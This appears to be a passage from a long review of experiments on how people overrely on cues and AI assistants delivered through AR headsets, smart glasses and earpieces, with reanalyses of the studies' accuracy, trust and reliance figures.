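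Looking at the scene may be the quickest check. In the table, it was not worth spending 20 seconds to check which exit was best. If the exit sign is right behind the arrow, checking takes about one second and gains nearly three, so it is worthwhile even for something this minor. A phone user has to look down and up again, so the glasses may make it quicker to check anything visible. But looking won't show whether a train has changed platform or, for most people, whether a mushroom is safe. Most pilots in the engine-fire experiment followed the checklist even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

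### Is a label perception or testimony?

Philosophers distinguish learning something by perceiving it from learning it by being told, which they call testimony. A label that a wearable display puts on a mushroom seems to involve both. The wearer sees the mushroom and the word "chanterelle", but the belief that it is a chanterelle depends on the word being right, as it would if a companion had said it. Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need evidence that a speaker is reliable or may believe the speaker unless they have reason for doubt. On either view, learning that the source is unreliable is a reason to drop the belief.

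A companion, though, vouches for the claim and can take the blame for it. It isn't clear that a model vouches for anything, so the label may be more like a thermometer reading, which people trust because the instrument has a good record. Other kinds of output are closer to perception. Someone who hears a faint voice through hearing enhancement hears the voice itself, much as someone with binoculars sees the bird. A wearer who sees a virtual advertisement on a passer-by's jersey has a false perception, but hasn't been given a claim to accept or reject.

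I think most of what current glasses deliver is therefore closer to testimony or an instrument reading than to perception, even though it arrives through the eyes and ears. This limits the argument from distal attribution. It also limits the idea of epistemic deference, because a person can defer to a machine only if they can tell its judgement from their own, so the wearer who is fooled by the jersey hasn't deferred.

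The difference also matters for blame. Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias negligent only if a person with the expertise the role requires could, with effort, have recognised the contrary evidence. By this standard, a mushroom expert who ignores the gills is negligent, but someone who could not have known that the jersey was virtual is not.

### Which premises can be tested

Researchers can test most of the case by giving people the same wrong information in different ways. They could randomly assign wearers to receive it on request or unprompted, with or without a source, and with two or twenty seconds to respond. If people accepted it equally often under all these conditions, these premises would be much weaker. Experimenters should also vary the stakes and tell some wearers the true error rate. Wearers who then started to check had probably misjudged the system's accuracy,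 while those who still didn't might find checking too much effort.

Experiments could also partly test whether output works as testimony or as perception. An experimenter could tell wearers halfway through that a cue is often wrong. Wearers who treat the cue as a claim should then follow it less, while those who keep turning towards it against their better judgement are responding more as Rosenberg does to the car wash. Rosenberg's feedback loop is harder to study, because a realistic test would mean deceiving people about what is around them, but a study with informed consent could compare an adaptive sales pitch with a fixed one. The premise about fitting the scene has been tested most directly, in experiments that compare cues attached to objects with cues fixed in place on the display.

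## Experiments with visual cues placed in the wearer's view

Most experiments on cues attached to objects use search tasks. The participant looks for a target while a cue marks its likely location, and on some trials the cue is wrong. Because people can also search without a cue, researchers can measure how much correct cues improve performance and wrong ones worsen it. They can also place something else in the scene, away from the cue, and see whether participants notice it.

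### Cues that draw attention away from the rest of the scene

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens asked 16 military personnel to pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. Cues marked some of the targets. The cues were always right in one condition and right 75% of the time in the other. They helped participants detect targets they expected, but drew their attention away from targets they didn't expect.

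Even an accurate cue can do harm through attentional tunnelling, in which the cue draws the wearer's attention away from other things in view. A soldier may find the cued object but overlook a more dangerous one beside it. This is a different problem from following a wrong cue, which leads the soldier to pick the wrong object.

Tunnelling was worse when the cues were accurate. Yeh and Wickens found that both the benefit of cueing and the tunnelling shrank when reliability fell. Similarly, Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that people detected unexpected targets that appeared along with a cued object more often when the cueing was only partly reliable. Presumably people who don't fully trust a cue keep looking around. Designers who improve a cue may therefore make users less likely to see whatever it leaves out.

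The 2001 experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. With more realistic images, participants relied more on the cues when the cues were reliable. Yeh found that realism had no direct influence on trust, and attributed its effects to the targets being harder to see in the more realistic scene. People may have relied on the cue because they had more trouble finding the target themselves, rather than because they gave extra weight to information that fit the scene. The same ambiguity affects a much newer headset experiment, described below.

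### An arrow, a map and a picture

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed results on wrong cues in a headset. The 56 participants, from an introductory psychology course, wore a HoloLens 2, an AR headset with see-through lenses. They sat facing a half circle of 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks and placed on shelves, tables and the floor. At the start of each trial, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The participant then searched the room, looked straight at the object that seemed to match, and pressed a button.

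Everyone searched without help on some trials and with each of these cues on others:

- An arrow pointed towards the target however the participant turned their head, and became a circle once they were looking at the target. This was the only world-referenced cue.
- A small map, fixed in place on the display, showed all the objects from above with a box around the target.
- A picture of the target stayed on the display but gave no location.

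For half of the participants, the cues were always right. For the other 28, they were wrong on two of the 12 trials with each cue (17%), and the instructions warned this group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable. The errors were hard to spot because the target was not in the room and the arrow or map indicated a similar object that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response on these trials was to select a plain blue block that stood for "not present".

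When the cue was right, participants were correct on 89% of trials with the arrow and 80% with the picture, compared with 65% without an aid. The arrow also saved about 10 seconds per search, while the picture slowed them down. When the cue was wrong, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow but only to 43% with the picture. The map, which also gave a location, produced almost the same results as the arrow on these trials.

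The comparison between the arrow and the picture is not quite fair, because only the arrow gave false information. On error trials it pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the real target, which was missing from the room. Participants using the picture only had to notice that nothing in the room matched it. Sometimes showing a picture of the wrong object could make the test fairer.

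There were also only 56 error trials per cue type, two for each of the 28 participants, so 13% is about seven correct responses and 43% is about 24. Some percentages in the paper's text are also inconsistent. Warden and colleagues report 43% accuracy when the picture was wrong, then write that participants correctly chose the blue block on 57% of those trials. They give an error rate of about 92% with a wrong arrow or map, although 13% accuracy implies 87%, and an unaided error rate of about 30%, although 65% accuracy implies 35%. The journal version adds that participants caught 23% of the wrong cues overall, which matches the average of 13%, 13% and 43%, so those figures are probably correct. Whichever figures are used, participants were less accurate with a wrong arrow than with a wrong picture.

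### How reliable a cue has to be

These results make it possible to estimate when each cue is worth having. At 83% reliability, overall accuracy is

- with the arrow, 0.83 × 89% + 0.17 × 13% ≈ 76%
- with the picture, 0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 43% ≈ 74%.

Accuracy was nine points higher with the arrow than with the picture when the cue was right, but only two points higher overall. If r is the share of trials on which the cue is right, accuracy in per cent is 13 + 76r with the arrow and 43 + 37r with the picture. Unaided accuracy was 65%, so the arrow improves on no aid only when the cue is right on more than about 68% of trials, and the picture does so above about 59%. The arrow and the picture give equal accuracy at about 77%.

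| Reliability of the cue | Accuracy with the arrow | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% | 76% | 65% |
| 83% (as tested) | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| 77% | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| 68% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| 59% | 58% | 65% | 65% |

The table's untested rows assume that people would behave the same way at other levels of reliability, which they probably wouldn't. Yeh and Wickens found that people relied less on less reliable cues, so users of a poor arrow might catch more of its mistakes than the table implies, and users of an arrow that was almost always right might catch fewer than 13%. The unaided figure averages all searches without a cue. A better comparison for the error trials would be how often unaided people notice that a target is missing, but the researchers don't report that separately.

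The table also counts every mistake equally. In 100 searches at 83% reliability, arrow users would make about 15 mistakes when the cue was wrong and 9 when it was right. Picture users would make about 10 when the cue was wrong and 17 when it was right. If a mistake made with a wrong cue does more than about one and a half times the harm of a mistake made with a right one, the picture is the better choice even at 83% reliability. But this calculation leaves out time, and the picture took about 15 seconds longer than the arrow.

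Participants would have done better by following the arrow every time, which would have made them right on 83% of trials instead of 76%. Out of 100 arrows, they caught about two of the 17 wrong ones but failed to select the target on about nine of the 83 right ones. Checking this inaccurate would be worthwhile only if following a wrong arrow did more than four times as much harm as abandoning a right one. That could easily be true for a soldier choosing what to fire at, but probably not for a shopper looking for a brand of rice. Participants rarely detected the arrow's errors, as the 13% figure shows, but they might not have benefited from trusting it less unless they also had a better way to check it.

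### Why the better cue did more harm

Warden and colleagues explain the results with a standard model of visual search, in which people inspect one object after another and stop when they find the target. On average they find it halfway through, so the time needed is

a + nT/2,

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to reject one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A perfect arrow reduces this to a + T because the person inspects only one object. With 48 objects and the researchers' estimate of 0.40 seconds for T, the arrow should save 23 × 0.40 = 9.2 seconds, close to the 10 seconds it actually saved.

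The arrow removes the inspections that would reveal a mistake. People with the picture compare it with one object after another and get used to rejecting near matches. Because the picture stays on the display, they can also make the final comparison side by side. People with the arrow check only one object, relying on a memory several seconds old, and that object is both a close match and where the arrow pointed. The researchers think the arrow makes this final confirmation faster, but more prone to error when the cue is wrong.

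The response times in the journal version support this account. Participants who followed a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took about 41. Rejecting the arrow meant deciding that the target was nowhere in the room, which could require looking at all the other objects. Acting on a slight doubt therefore meant about 30 more seconds of work. Participants had little reason to do it, since they received course credit for taking part and nobody told them after each trial whether they had been right.

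Even with the arrow, though, people responded more slowly on average when the cue was wrong, so some of them must have noticed a problem and hesitated. Warden and colleagues relate the overall pattern to what automation researchers call the lumberjack principle, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The more an automated aid helps when it is right, the worse people tend to do when it fails.

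It isn't clear how much of this is specific to AR. The map was fixed on the display, like a map on a phone screen, and people followed its errors as often as the arrow's. Both the arrow and the map gave a precise location, so the experiment is better evidence that precise directions discourage checking than that attaching a cue to the world does. Moving a cue from the centre of the display to 12.6 degrees lower also had no significant effect on speed or accuracy. Earlier military research by Yeh and others, which Warden and colleagues cite, compared worn and handheld displays more directly. Correct cues helped soldiers more on a headset than on a handheld display, but cues that marked something that wasn't a target caused more trouble on the headset.

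### Mistakes made by a real vision model

The wrong cues in Warden's experiment were scripted, a method known as Wizard of Oz because a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. A real model may fail differently. Poor lighting or a cluttered background can cause errors, and the model may confuse objects that no human would. It may also change its answer as the wearer moves and the camera gets a better view. The arrow then jumps from one object to another, which gives the wearer a reason for doubt that a scripted arrow does not.

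Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024), tested visual cues with 53 participants and YOLOv5, a widely used object recognition model. The cues were correct 88.9% of the time for one group and always correct for the other. The group with imperfect cues performed much worse, and wrong cues often misled them.

*Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024) describes the set-up in more detail. The 25 people with the real model and the 28 with perfect cues wore a Varjo XR-3, a headset that, like the Vision Pro, shows camera images of the room. A second camera on the headset supplied the model's images. The cue was again an arrow, and the objects were about a metre away.

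The bias was larger than in the scripted experiment, and Raikwar attributes the difference to the higher reliability of the cues. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people become less vigilant as cues improve. But the explanation rests on a comparison between two experiments that used different headsets, participants and kinds of error. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign people at random to real or scripted mistakes at the same error rate. The experiment does show that the problem isn't an artefact of scripted errors, and that any warning signs the live model gave were not enough to stop people following it.

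### Seeing through walls

In search tasks, the cue marks the answer and the person checks whether it fits. Many everyday decisions also involve weighing several facts. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, studied one such decision in a real two-floor building. (This is Evan Suma Rosenberg, not the author of the chapter on manipulation, and the team is not the one that built VisionClaw.)

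The 32 participants had 20 seconds to choose which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a cup soonest. They had to count one second for each metre of walking and 15 seconds for each person in the queue. For example, a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, which is faster than the 65 seconds for a machine 20 metres away with three people waiting. The best choice earned one point, the two middle choices earned half a point each, and the worst earned nothing.

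Participants saw the information through an Apple Vision Pro in two ways. The "X-ray" view showed the building's layout, the machines and the people in the queues at full size in their actual positions, as if the walls were transparent. The other view was a flat map. On half of the trials, a simulated AI also recommended a machine. In each set of eight recommendations, five were the best choice, two were middling and one was the worst, so the AI's score on the same scale was 0.75.

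Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to improve reliance by sparing people the effort of matching a map to the building, but their results were different.

| Measure | X-ray view | Flat map |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Median score with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Overreliance, mean trials out of 8 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Underreliance, mean trials out of 8 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
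| Median rate of errors when pointing to the chosen machine | 0 | 0.08 |

Three of the eight recommendations were not the best option, and participants accepted roughly 47% of these with the X-ray view and 24% with the map. Compared with having no AI, correct recommendations raised scores and wrong ones lowered them with the X-ray view, but neither made a significant difference with the map. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's suggestion. With the X-ray view, participants more often started from the suggestion.

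Participants did much worse with the X-ray view even without any AI, which suggests that they relied on the AI's advice because the options were hard to judge. Figures in a queue overlapped, so people had trouble counting them, and a machine behind a wall looked close even if the walk to it was long. People who can't easily judge the options themselves have more reason to rely on the AI, and they are also worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The advice may also have been more persuasive because it appeared in the building itself, and a few participants said that its realistic, embodied look made them trust it more, but the difficulty of the view is a simpler explanation.

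The underreliance results support this second interpretation. Participants rejected good suggestions about twice as often with the X-ray view as with the map, but they should have rejected fewer if the X-ray view had mainly increased their trust. Liu and colleagues still describe overreliance as the main problem, because it was more common than random choice would produce, while underreliance was less common. Random choice is a very low standard for underreliance, since someone choosing at random from four machines would reject most good suggestions.

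As with Warden's arrow, it is unclear whether the participants should have relied less on the AI. Accepting every recommendation would have earned 0.75, more than the typical participant earned with the X-ray view. With the map, participants working alone did better than the AI, so they had good reason to treat its recommendations as a second opinion. But they could not have worked out whether they or the AI did better, because nobody told them how accurate the AI was or whether their choices had been right.

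More worrying, participants were about equally confident in all conditions, although they made much worse choices with the X-ray view. They don't seem to have realised how much harder the judgement had become. A wearer unaware of this has no particular reason to switch to a map or slow down.

The X-ray view had one clear advantage over the map. When participants pointed to where the machine was after choosing, they made fewer errors. Someone who picks the right exit on a map can still walk the wrong way, so a display might first show the options on a map, then show the chosen one in the building. Liu and colleagues recommend smooth transitions between the two views.

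### Missing what the cue leaves out

The newer experiments described so far tested whether people follow wrong cues. Testing for tunnelling requires something important in the scene that no cue marks. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three such experiments, on a wide desktop display, in an AR headset and in a moving virtual reality scene. Participants looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, higher-priority target, which was never cued.

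Cues made search more efficient in all three experiments. In the AR headset, combining a cue for the general direction with one for the exact location helped most, because the headset's display covered only part of the scene. Participants again followed wrong cues, slightly more often when they had two. The evidence for tunnelling was weaker. Warden reports only "a trend" towards missing the high-priority target, so these experiments don't firmly confirm what Yeh and Wickens found.

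Her participants knew that a high-priority target might appear, which may have protected them from inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that once people know something else might appear, they reserve some attention for it, and the experiment then measures how well they divide their attention.

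In a true test of inattentional blindness, the object must be entirely unexpected, the main task must not require anyone to detect it, and the researchers must measure directly whether people noticed it. In practice, each participant can provide only one such trial, because after that they know to look out for surprises.

A surgical guidance system can show where to cut while something goes wrong nearby. Dixon, Daly and colleagues studied this risk because people in aviation and the military had seen attention shift towards compelling displays. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), they found that surgeons using AR guidance missed unexpected objects. This extends the concern about tunnelling from volunteers looking for toy blocks to professionals doing the kind of work they trained for.

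Other evidence from surgery is less clear. In another experiment, participants watched part of a video of a robotic kidney operation with no guidance, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. Some also had to count an instrument's movements. The extra mental load had a significant effect on whether people noticed foreign objects, but the type of guidance did not. Watching a video is much easier than operating, so this doesn't refute the result from Dixon and colleagues, but it suggests that mental load may matter as much as what the display shows. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, four of them about AR in surgery, and concluded that most did not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors.

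The reason a surgeon misses something affects which remedies are likely to work. If people miss rare events that they know are possible, training and reminders may help. If an event is truly unexpected, Hults and colleagues suggest a second reviewer with a different task, because standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predict who will notice it. Someone wearing AR glasses in the street usually has no second reviewer. A reminder that the glasses mark only some hazards might lead wearers to partly expect unmarked ones, but none of these experiments tested that with wearers.

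### A few dozen trials compared with months of use

In Warden's 2023 experiment, each participant in the group with imperfect cues saw six wrong cues. Participants in the coffee machine experiment received 16 recommendations, six of which were not the best option. Participants in neither experiment found out after each trial whether they had chosen well, so the results describe how people treat an unfamiliar aid. Someone who wears glasses with such cues for months will sometimes discover that a cue was wrong, and may learn which kinds to check. They may also stop checking altogether after hundreds of good cues. Both seem plausible, and short search tasks can't show which is more common.

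Longer experiments would be expensive, especially with accurate cues. The error rates in these cueing experiments ranged from about 11% to 25%, partly because researchers need errors to happen during the session. With an arrow that was right 99% of the time, Warden and colleagues would have needed about 5,600 arrow trials, or 200 per participant instead of 12, to collect the same 56 errors. Yet the work on tunnelling suggests that people may be least watchful when cues are highly reliable.

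Search tasks also reveal little about belief. When a participant picks the wrong block, the trial ends and the mistake has no further consequences. But a wearer who accepts the wrong name for a plant may remember it, repeat it to other people and use it to identify the next plant. Nobody in these experiments asked participants later what they remembered or still believed. Unlike an arrow, an assistant that talks can also give reasons and answer questions, which might make its mistakes easier to catch or more convincing.

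## Studies of AI assistants worn on the head or in the ear

Unlike an arrow, which can only point, an assistant that runs on a large language model can give instructions, answer questions about them and speak up during a conversation. Researchers have begun to put such assistants into headsets, glasses and earpieces, mostly to find out whether they work and whether people like them. One researcher also planted errors in the assistant's instructions and counted how often people followed them.

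### Wrong instructions at a juice mixer

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a Vienna master's thesis, reports two laboratory experiments. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 headset and operated a small machine that mixes coloured water. They could all read the machine's manual in the headset, and some could also talk to an assistant that answered from the same manual in text and speech. Everyone did the same three tasks in order of increasing difficulty.

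In the first experiment, the assistant gave accurate guidance. Eighteen people had the manual and the assistant, and another 18 had only the manual. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, both groups rated their trust in the system at about 3.5 after the first task, and the ratings changed little after that. People with the assistant looked at its chat window longer than at the manual (224 seconds against 151 in the first task). In this group, people who trusted the system more also reported less mental workload (correlations of −0.59 to −0.71). The correlations were weaker in the group without the assistant (−0.33 to −0.57). People may have left some of the thinking to the assistant, or they may have trusted it because it felt easy to use. Trust did not correlate significantly with where they looked.

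The second experiment involved 18 new people, all with the assistant. In the first task, it gave wrong instructions at three of the 16 steps:

- It said to put plain water in the smaller vessel instead of the larger one, just after saying to put red water in the smaller one.
- It said to insert the sensors before putting the lid on, instead of after.
- It named pump 3 instead of pump 4.

The manual remained correct, and the headset showed the relevant page beside the chat window. Participants did not learn about the planted errors until the end of the session. The assistant's guidance was accurate in the other two tasks.

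Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. Five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three, so in total people followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%). The share of people who followed the wrong instruction fell from 44% at the first error to 33% at the last, a difference of only two people.

Checking was much easier in the juice mixer task than in Warden's search experiment, where rejecting a wrong arrow could mean searching the whole room. People using the mixer could see the correct instruction with a glance, but they still followed more than a third of the errors.

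### Whether trust led people to follow the errors

Rejc found a correlation of 0.59 between people's trust in the AI and the number of errors they followed. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. The correlation also doesn't show that trust caused the errors, partly because people gave these trust ratings after the first task, when they had already followed the errors or caught them. Ratings from before the task were much closer together.

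| Average trust (1 to 5) | Before the tasks | After task 1 (three errors) | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one error (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

The groups differed by 0.16 points at the start and by 0.75 after the first task. It seems more likely that people lost trust because they caught the assistant making mistakes than that trusting people were easier to mislead. This reading is tentative because the difference between the two groups' declines was not statistically significant.

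Skill or care could also explain part of the correlation. People who followed errors also performed worse in the later tasks, when all the guidance was right. They completed 89% and 77% of the steps correctly, compared with 96% and 88% for the others. In the first task, the figures were 69% and 94%. Each error followed lowered a person's score by one step in 16, or about six percentage points, and this group followed 1.9 errors on average, so the planted errors directly account for only about 12 points of the 25-point gap. The rest came from other mistakes, although one wrong step may have led to another.

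Rejc also concludes from the eye-tracking data that people with more trust checked less. Trust correlated at 0.33 with time spent looking at the chat window and at −0.24 with time spent on the manual (−0.33 by a rank-based method). These correlations are modest, and they pool all three tasks, so each person counts three times and the results look more certain than they are. In the task that contained the errors, time spent on the manual had almost no correlation with the number of errors followed (−0.10). People who followed errors looked at the manual slightly longer on average than those who did not (333 seconds against 289).

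Looking at the manual was not enough to prevent overreliance. Some people may have read the right page without noticing the contradiction, and others may have noticed it and sided with the assistant. Rejc counted both groups as overreliant, along with people who never checked. Separate counts would show how much of the overreliance came from not looking and how much from deferring to the assistant, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as different problems.

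Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence that errors reduce trust. After the first task, average trust was 2.63 among people who had received wrong guidance and 3.51 among those with the accurate assistant. Nearly half of that gap existed before the task, when the averages were 3.08 and 3.48. The wording also changed between questionnaires, with people rating "the AR system with AI support" in the first and "the AI" in the second. Still, trust fell by 0.45 points in the group with wrong guidance and hardly changed in the other, so the errors probably reduced trust somewhat.

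Trust did not recover over the next 34 steps, even though the assistant described all of them correctly. A few early mistakes may therefore make people doubt a system that is now reliable, which could lead to underreliance. Rejc measured only how often people followed wrong instructions, not how often they refused correct ones.

The study was small, and no group received the same wrong instructions on a phone or laptop. It therefore shows that people wearing a headset sometimes follow an assistant's mistakes, but not that the headset makes them more likely to. The thesis has not gone through peer review, although a conference on conversational interfaces accepted a short paper about the second experiment.

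### High trust in correct instructions

*From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025) seems to offer more direct evidence that AR increases trust. The researchers asked 16 people, all new to both tasks, to make pour-over coffee and build a simple electronic circuit with instructions from an Apple Vision Pro. Participants said they were generally sceptical of text from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but none expressed similar doubts about the instructions in the headset. They rated their trust in the instructions at 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit. Six said they trusted the instructions completely, and two said they had no doubts until they failed the task.

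Zhang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the instructions because they seemed to belong to the physical task. They add that the simple display, which gave no source, may have encouraged people to accept the text uncritically. This resembles Rosenberg's argument that information has more influence when it fits the scene.

But this trust was not overreliance, because participants had good reason to trust the instructions. The researchers adapted the coffee instructions from a wikiHow guide and the circuit instructions from a YouTube tutorial, then refined both for clarity. They planted no errors and report no wrong instructions.

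The comparison with chatbots is also uneven, because people gave their opinion of chatbots in general and then of a single coffee recipe that researchers gave them in a laboratory. They might have trusted the same recipe just as much on paper. A fairer test would show the same text, with the same stated author, on a headset and on a phone, and would include some mistakes in the text.

The experiment does show that people can follow instructions without thinking about them. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that clear instructions led them to carry out steps automatically. Some waited for the water to boil before moving on, although they didn't need to. One set the scale to zero without realising it was for weighing the water. None of this involved wrong output, but someone who doesn't know what the scale is for is unlikely to notice a wrong instruction about it.

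### Questions that interrupt automatic following

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether short questions, which they call reflective prompts, help people understand what they are doing. In earlier design sessions, nine people tried 11 kinds of prompt. They disliked being told to pause and reflect, which one called "a bit bossy", and often ignored requests to assess their own understanding. They preferred questions about whether a step was necessary, how it affected the result and what would happen if they did something differently.

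In the experiment, each person did one task with these questions and the other without. At about half of the steps, a question appeared in small yellow text three seconds after the instruction. Participants could also click on words in the instructions for more detail. Afterwards, they took a multiple-choice quiz on each task.

Quiz scores were 0.66 standard deviations higher with the questions. People also looked for more information, with a click rate about 68% higher at the steps with questions. Both differences were statistically significant. More people completed the task successfully with the questions (about 94% against 69%), but this difference could have been due to chance. Most said the questions were neither distracting nor mentally demanding.

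People who had the questions did not feel they understood more. On the circuit task, they rated their understanding at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for people without the questions. Zhang and colleagues report this difference as significant, but they used a test meant for two scores from the same person, and different people did the circuit task in each condition. With a test for separate groups, the difference between the reported averages would fall just short of significance. More generally, how well people thought they understood a task did not correlate significantly with their quiz scores, so a confident wearer may be no better than an unsure one at spotting a bad instruction.

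The questions might help people catch mistakes, because asking why a step matters can reveal that it makes no sense. But most of them concern the task, not where the instructions came from, so people could still miss a plausible error such as the wrong pump number. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding questions about how the system arrived at its instructions. An experiment like Rejc's, with reflective prompts for half of the participants, could test both kinds of question.

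### Mistakes that happened by accident

Assistants also make mistakes that nobody planned. Liu and colleagues found some when they tested VisionClaw, their assistant for Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, with 12 people. Each person did four jobs with printed documents and household objects:

- copying the details of a receipt into a note
- drafting an email to a researcher about a paper
- looking up a book's review score and adding it to a shopping cart if the score was high enough
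- controlling a smart light bulb.

Participants did these jobs with VisionClaw, which could both see and act, and with two simpler systems. One was a pair of glasses whose assistant could see but not act, so participants had to finish the job on a phone. The other was a phone assistant that could act, but participants had to describe the document to it because it couldn't see.

VisionClaw was 13% to 37% faster than the other systems, and people found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating. It also had the lowest success rate, at 85%, compared with 90% for the phone assistant and 98% for the glasses that could not act, though these differences were not statistically significant. Most of VisionClaw's failures occurred because it misread small print, which was the main reason only seven of the 12 receipt notes were acceptable.

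The slowest method produced the fewest errors, perhaps because people who finish a note by hand have another chance to catch a misreading. One participant said that "you will always have to double check", but the researchers recorded whether each job succeeded, not whether people had checked it, so we can't tell whether VisionClaw's users noticed that their notes were wrong. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the systems.

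Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives during February and March 2026, each on about 14 days on average. They were comfortable giving it minor jobs but checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. This is sensible, since how much they checked depended on how much harm a mistake could do. They also found it hard to tell whether a job was still running or had silently failed. Once, when a wearer asked about a printed paper that had moved out of view, the system used an earlier image without being told to. This worked, but a wearer who doesn't know which image an answer came from may not know what to check it against.

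The four users had built the system and knew its weaknesses, so other people might check its responses less. The researchers logged what the users asked for and how quickly the system replied. Only 2% of requests got no response, but that figure doesn't measure how many responses were wrong or how many of the wrong ones the users believed.

*Conversational Successes and Breakdowns in Everyday Smart Glasses Use* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in 2025 when two of its authors wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have no display. They kept diaries, met weekly to discuss their experiences and grouped their conversations with the AI assistant into successes and breakdowns. One of the two wearers, Xiaoan Liu, later worked on VisionClaw.

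Some answers contradicted what the wearers could see or already knew. When one of the two asked about a bird in New York's Central Park, the assistant replied confidently that no bird was visible. It also told a wearer that an airport had no coffee shop when he was sure it had one. Zhu and colleagues write that such answers damaged trust, and that the wearers often discovered the cause, such as a blurred image, only when they read the logs.

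Both mistakes were easy to catch because the wearer had independent evidence. A traveller who had never been to the airport would probably have gone without coffee and never learned that the assistant was wrong. Diaries record only the errors people notice, so they can't show how often errors go unnoticed. The successes have the same problem. One wearer asked how big a cup was, heard that it was a standard 8 to 10 ounces, and was satisfied. A wearer given a wrong but plausible figure might have written the same entry.

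The two men also avoided talking to the glasses near other people. In a supermarket, one wanted to ask whether he could microwave a burrito, but felt embarrassed and read the label instead. The label was a better source, but embarrassment might also stop a wearer from asking a follow-up question about a doubtful answer, and with no display there may be no other quick way to query it.

### Whispered answers during a conversation

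People who get advice through an earpiece while talking to someone have even less time to check it. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words when it predicts that the wearer needs help. A small language model makes that prediction, and a larger one generates the words. The larger model can also override the prediction and output nothing.

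Fifteen people tested it through a bone-conduction headset, which leaves the ears open. They spent three to five minutes reading about a topic such as quantum mechanics or the life of an invented person, then answered questions about it in conversation. Each person did this without help, with the whispers, and with GPT-4o on a web page, using a new topic each time.

| | No help | Whispers | GPT-4o on a web page |
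|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 87% | 89% |
| Average time before answering | 3.3 s | 4.9 s | 13.4 s |
| How disruptive people found it (1 to 5) | Not applicable | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Everyone did the round without help first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement. Most of it must have come from the whispers, which means people were using them for about half of their answers. They took only 1.6 seconds longer to respond than they did without help, including the time needed to hear the whisper, which left little time to consider whether it was right.

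Answering quickly is a benefit when the whispers are accurate. Chen and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong ones, so we don't know how often people would have repeated them. The reading might have helped people reject a false answer, because it is often easier to recognise a fact than to recall it. But a hesitant speaker might say the first word they hear. Whispering a plausible false name on some questions would show which happens more often, and asking the same questions a day later would show whether people had come to believe the false name.

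The assistant's silence can also mislead people. In tests on invented conversations, the small model missed about one in ten of the moments when it should have helped, even when help one turn early or late was counted as correct. Someone who expects a whisper whenever they forget something might take silence to mean their answer is correct. That would be an omission error, which the experiment didn't measure either.

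The scale used to rate the whispers adds to the problem. It runs from 1 to 5, with 5 for highly relevant help that the wearer uses immediately and 3 for relevant help that the wearer doesn't act on. Participants rated the whispers 4.3 on average. A developer who tries to raise this score will favour whispers that people act on at once, which is desirable only if the whispers are right.

### How little of this work measures judgement

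Most of these researchers measured whether an assistant was fast, pleasant and useful. These are reasonable measures for a new device, but they provide little evidence of whether wearers can tell good output from bad.

| Study | People | Main measures | Wrong output | Counted how often people followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejc, first experiment | 36 | Trust, workload, gaze | None planted | No |
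| Rejc, second experiment | 18 | Trust, workload, gaze, performance | Planted | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | Understanding, information seeking, trust | None reported | No |
| Liu and colleagues, laboratory | 12 | Speed, success, workload, trust | Accidental | No |
| Liu and colleagues, daily use | 4 | Types of use, speed | Not counted | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 | Accuracy, speed, disruption | None planted | No |
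| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | Diaries and conversation logs | Accidental | No |

Only 18 of the 97 people in the table's laboratory experiments faced planted errors. Zhang and colleagues measured understanding, which is closer to judgement than speed or comfort is, but they didn't test whether it helped people reject bad advice. The two studies of daily use followed four and two people, all researchers studying their own use, and neither lasted more than about two months.

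Unless researchers also count mistakes, measures of speed and comfort can make overreliance look like an advantage of the device. Someone who accepts every answer will finish sooner and report less effort than someone who checks.

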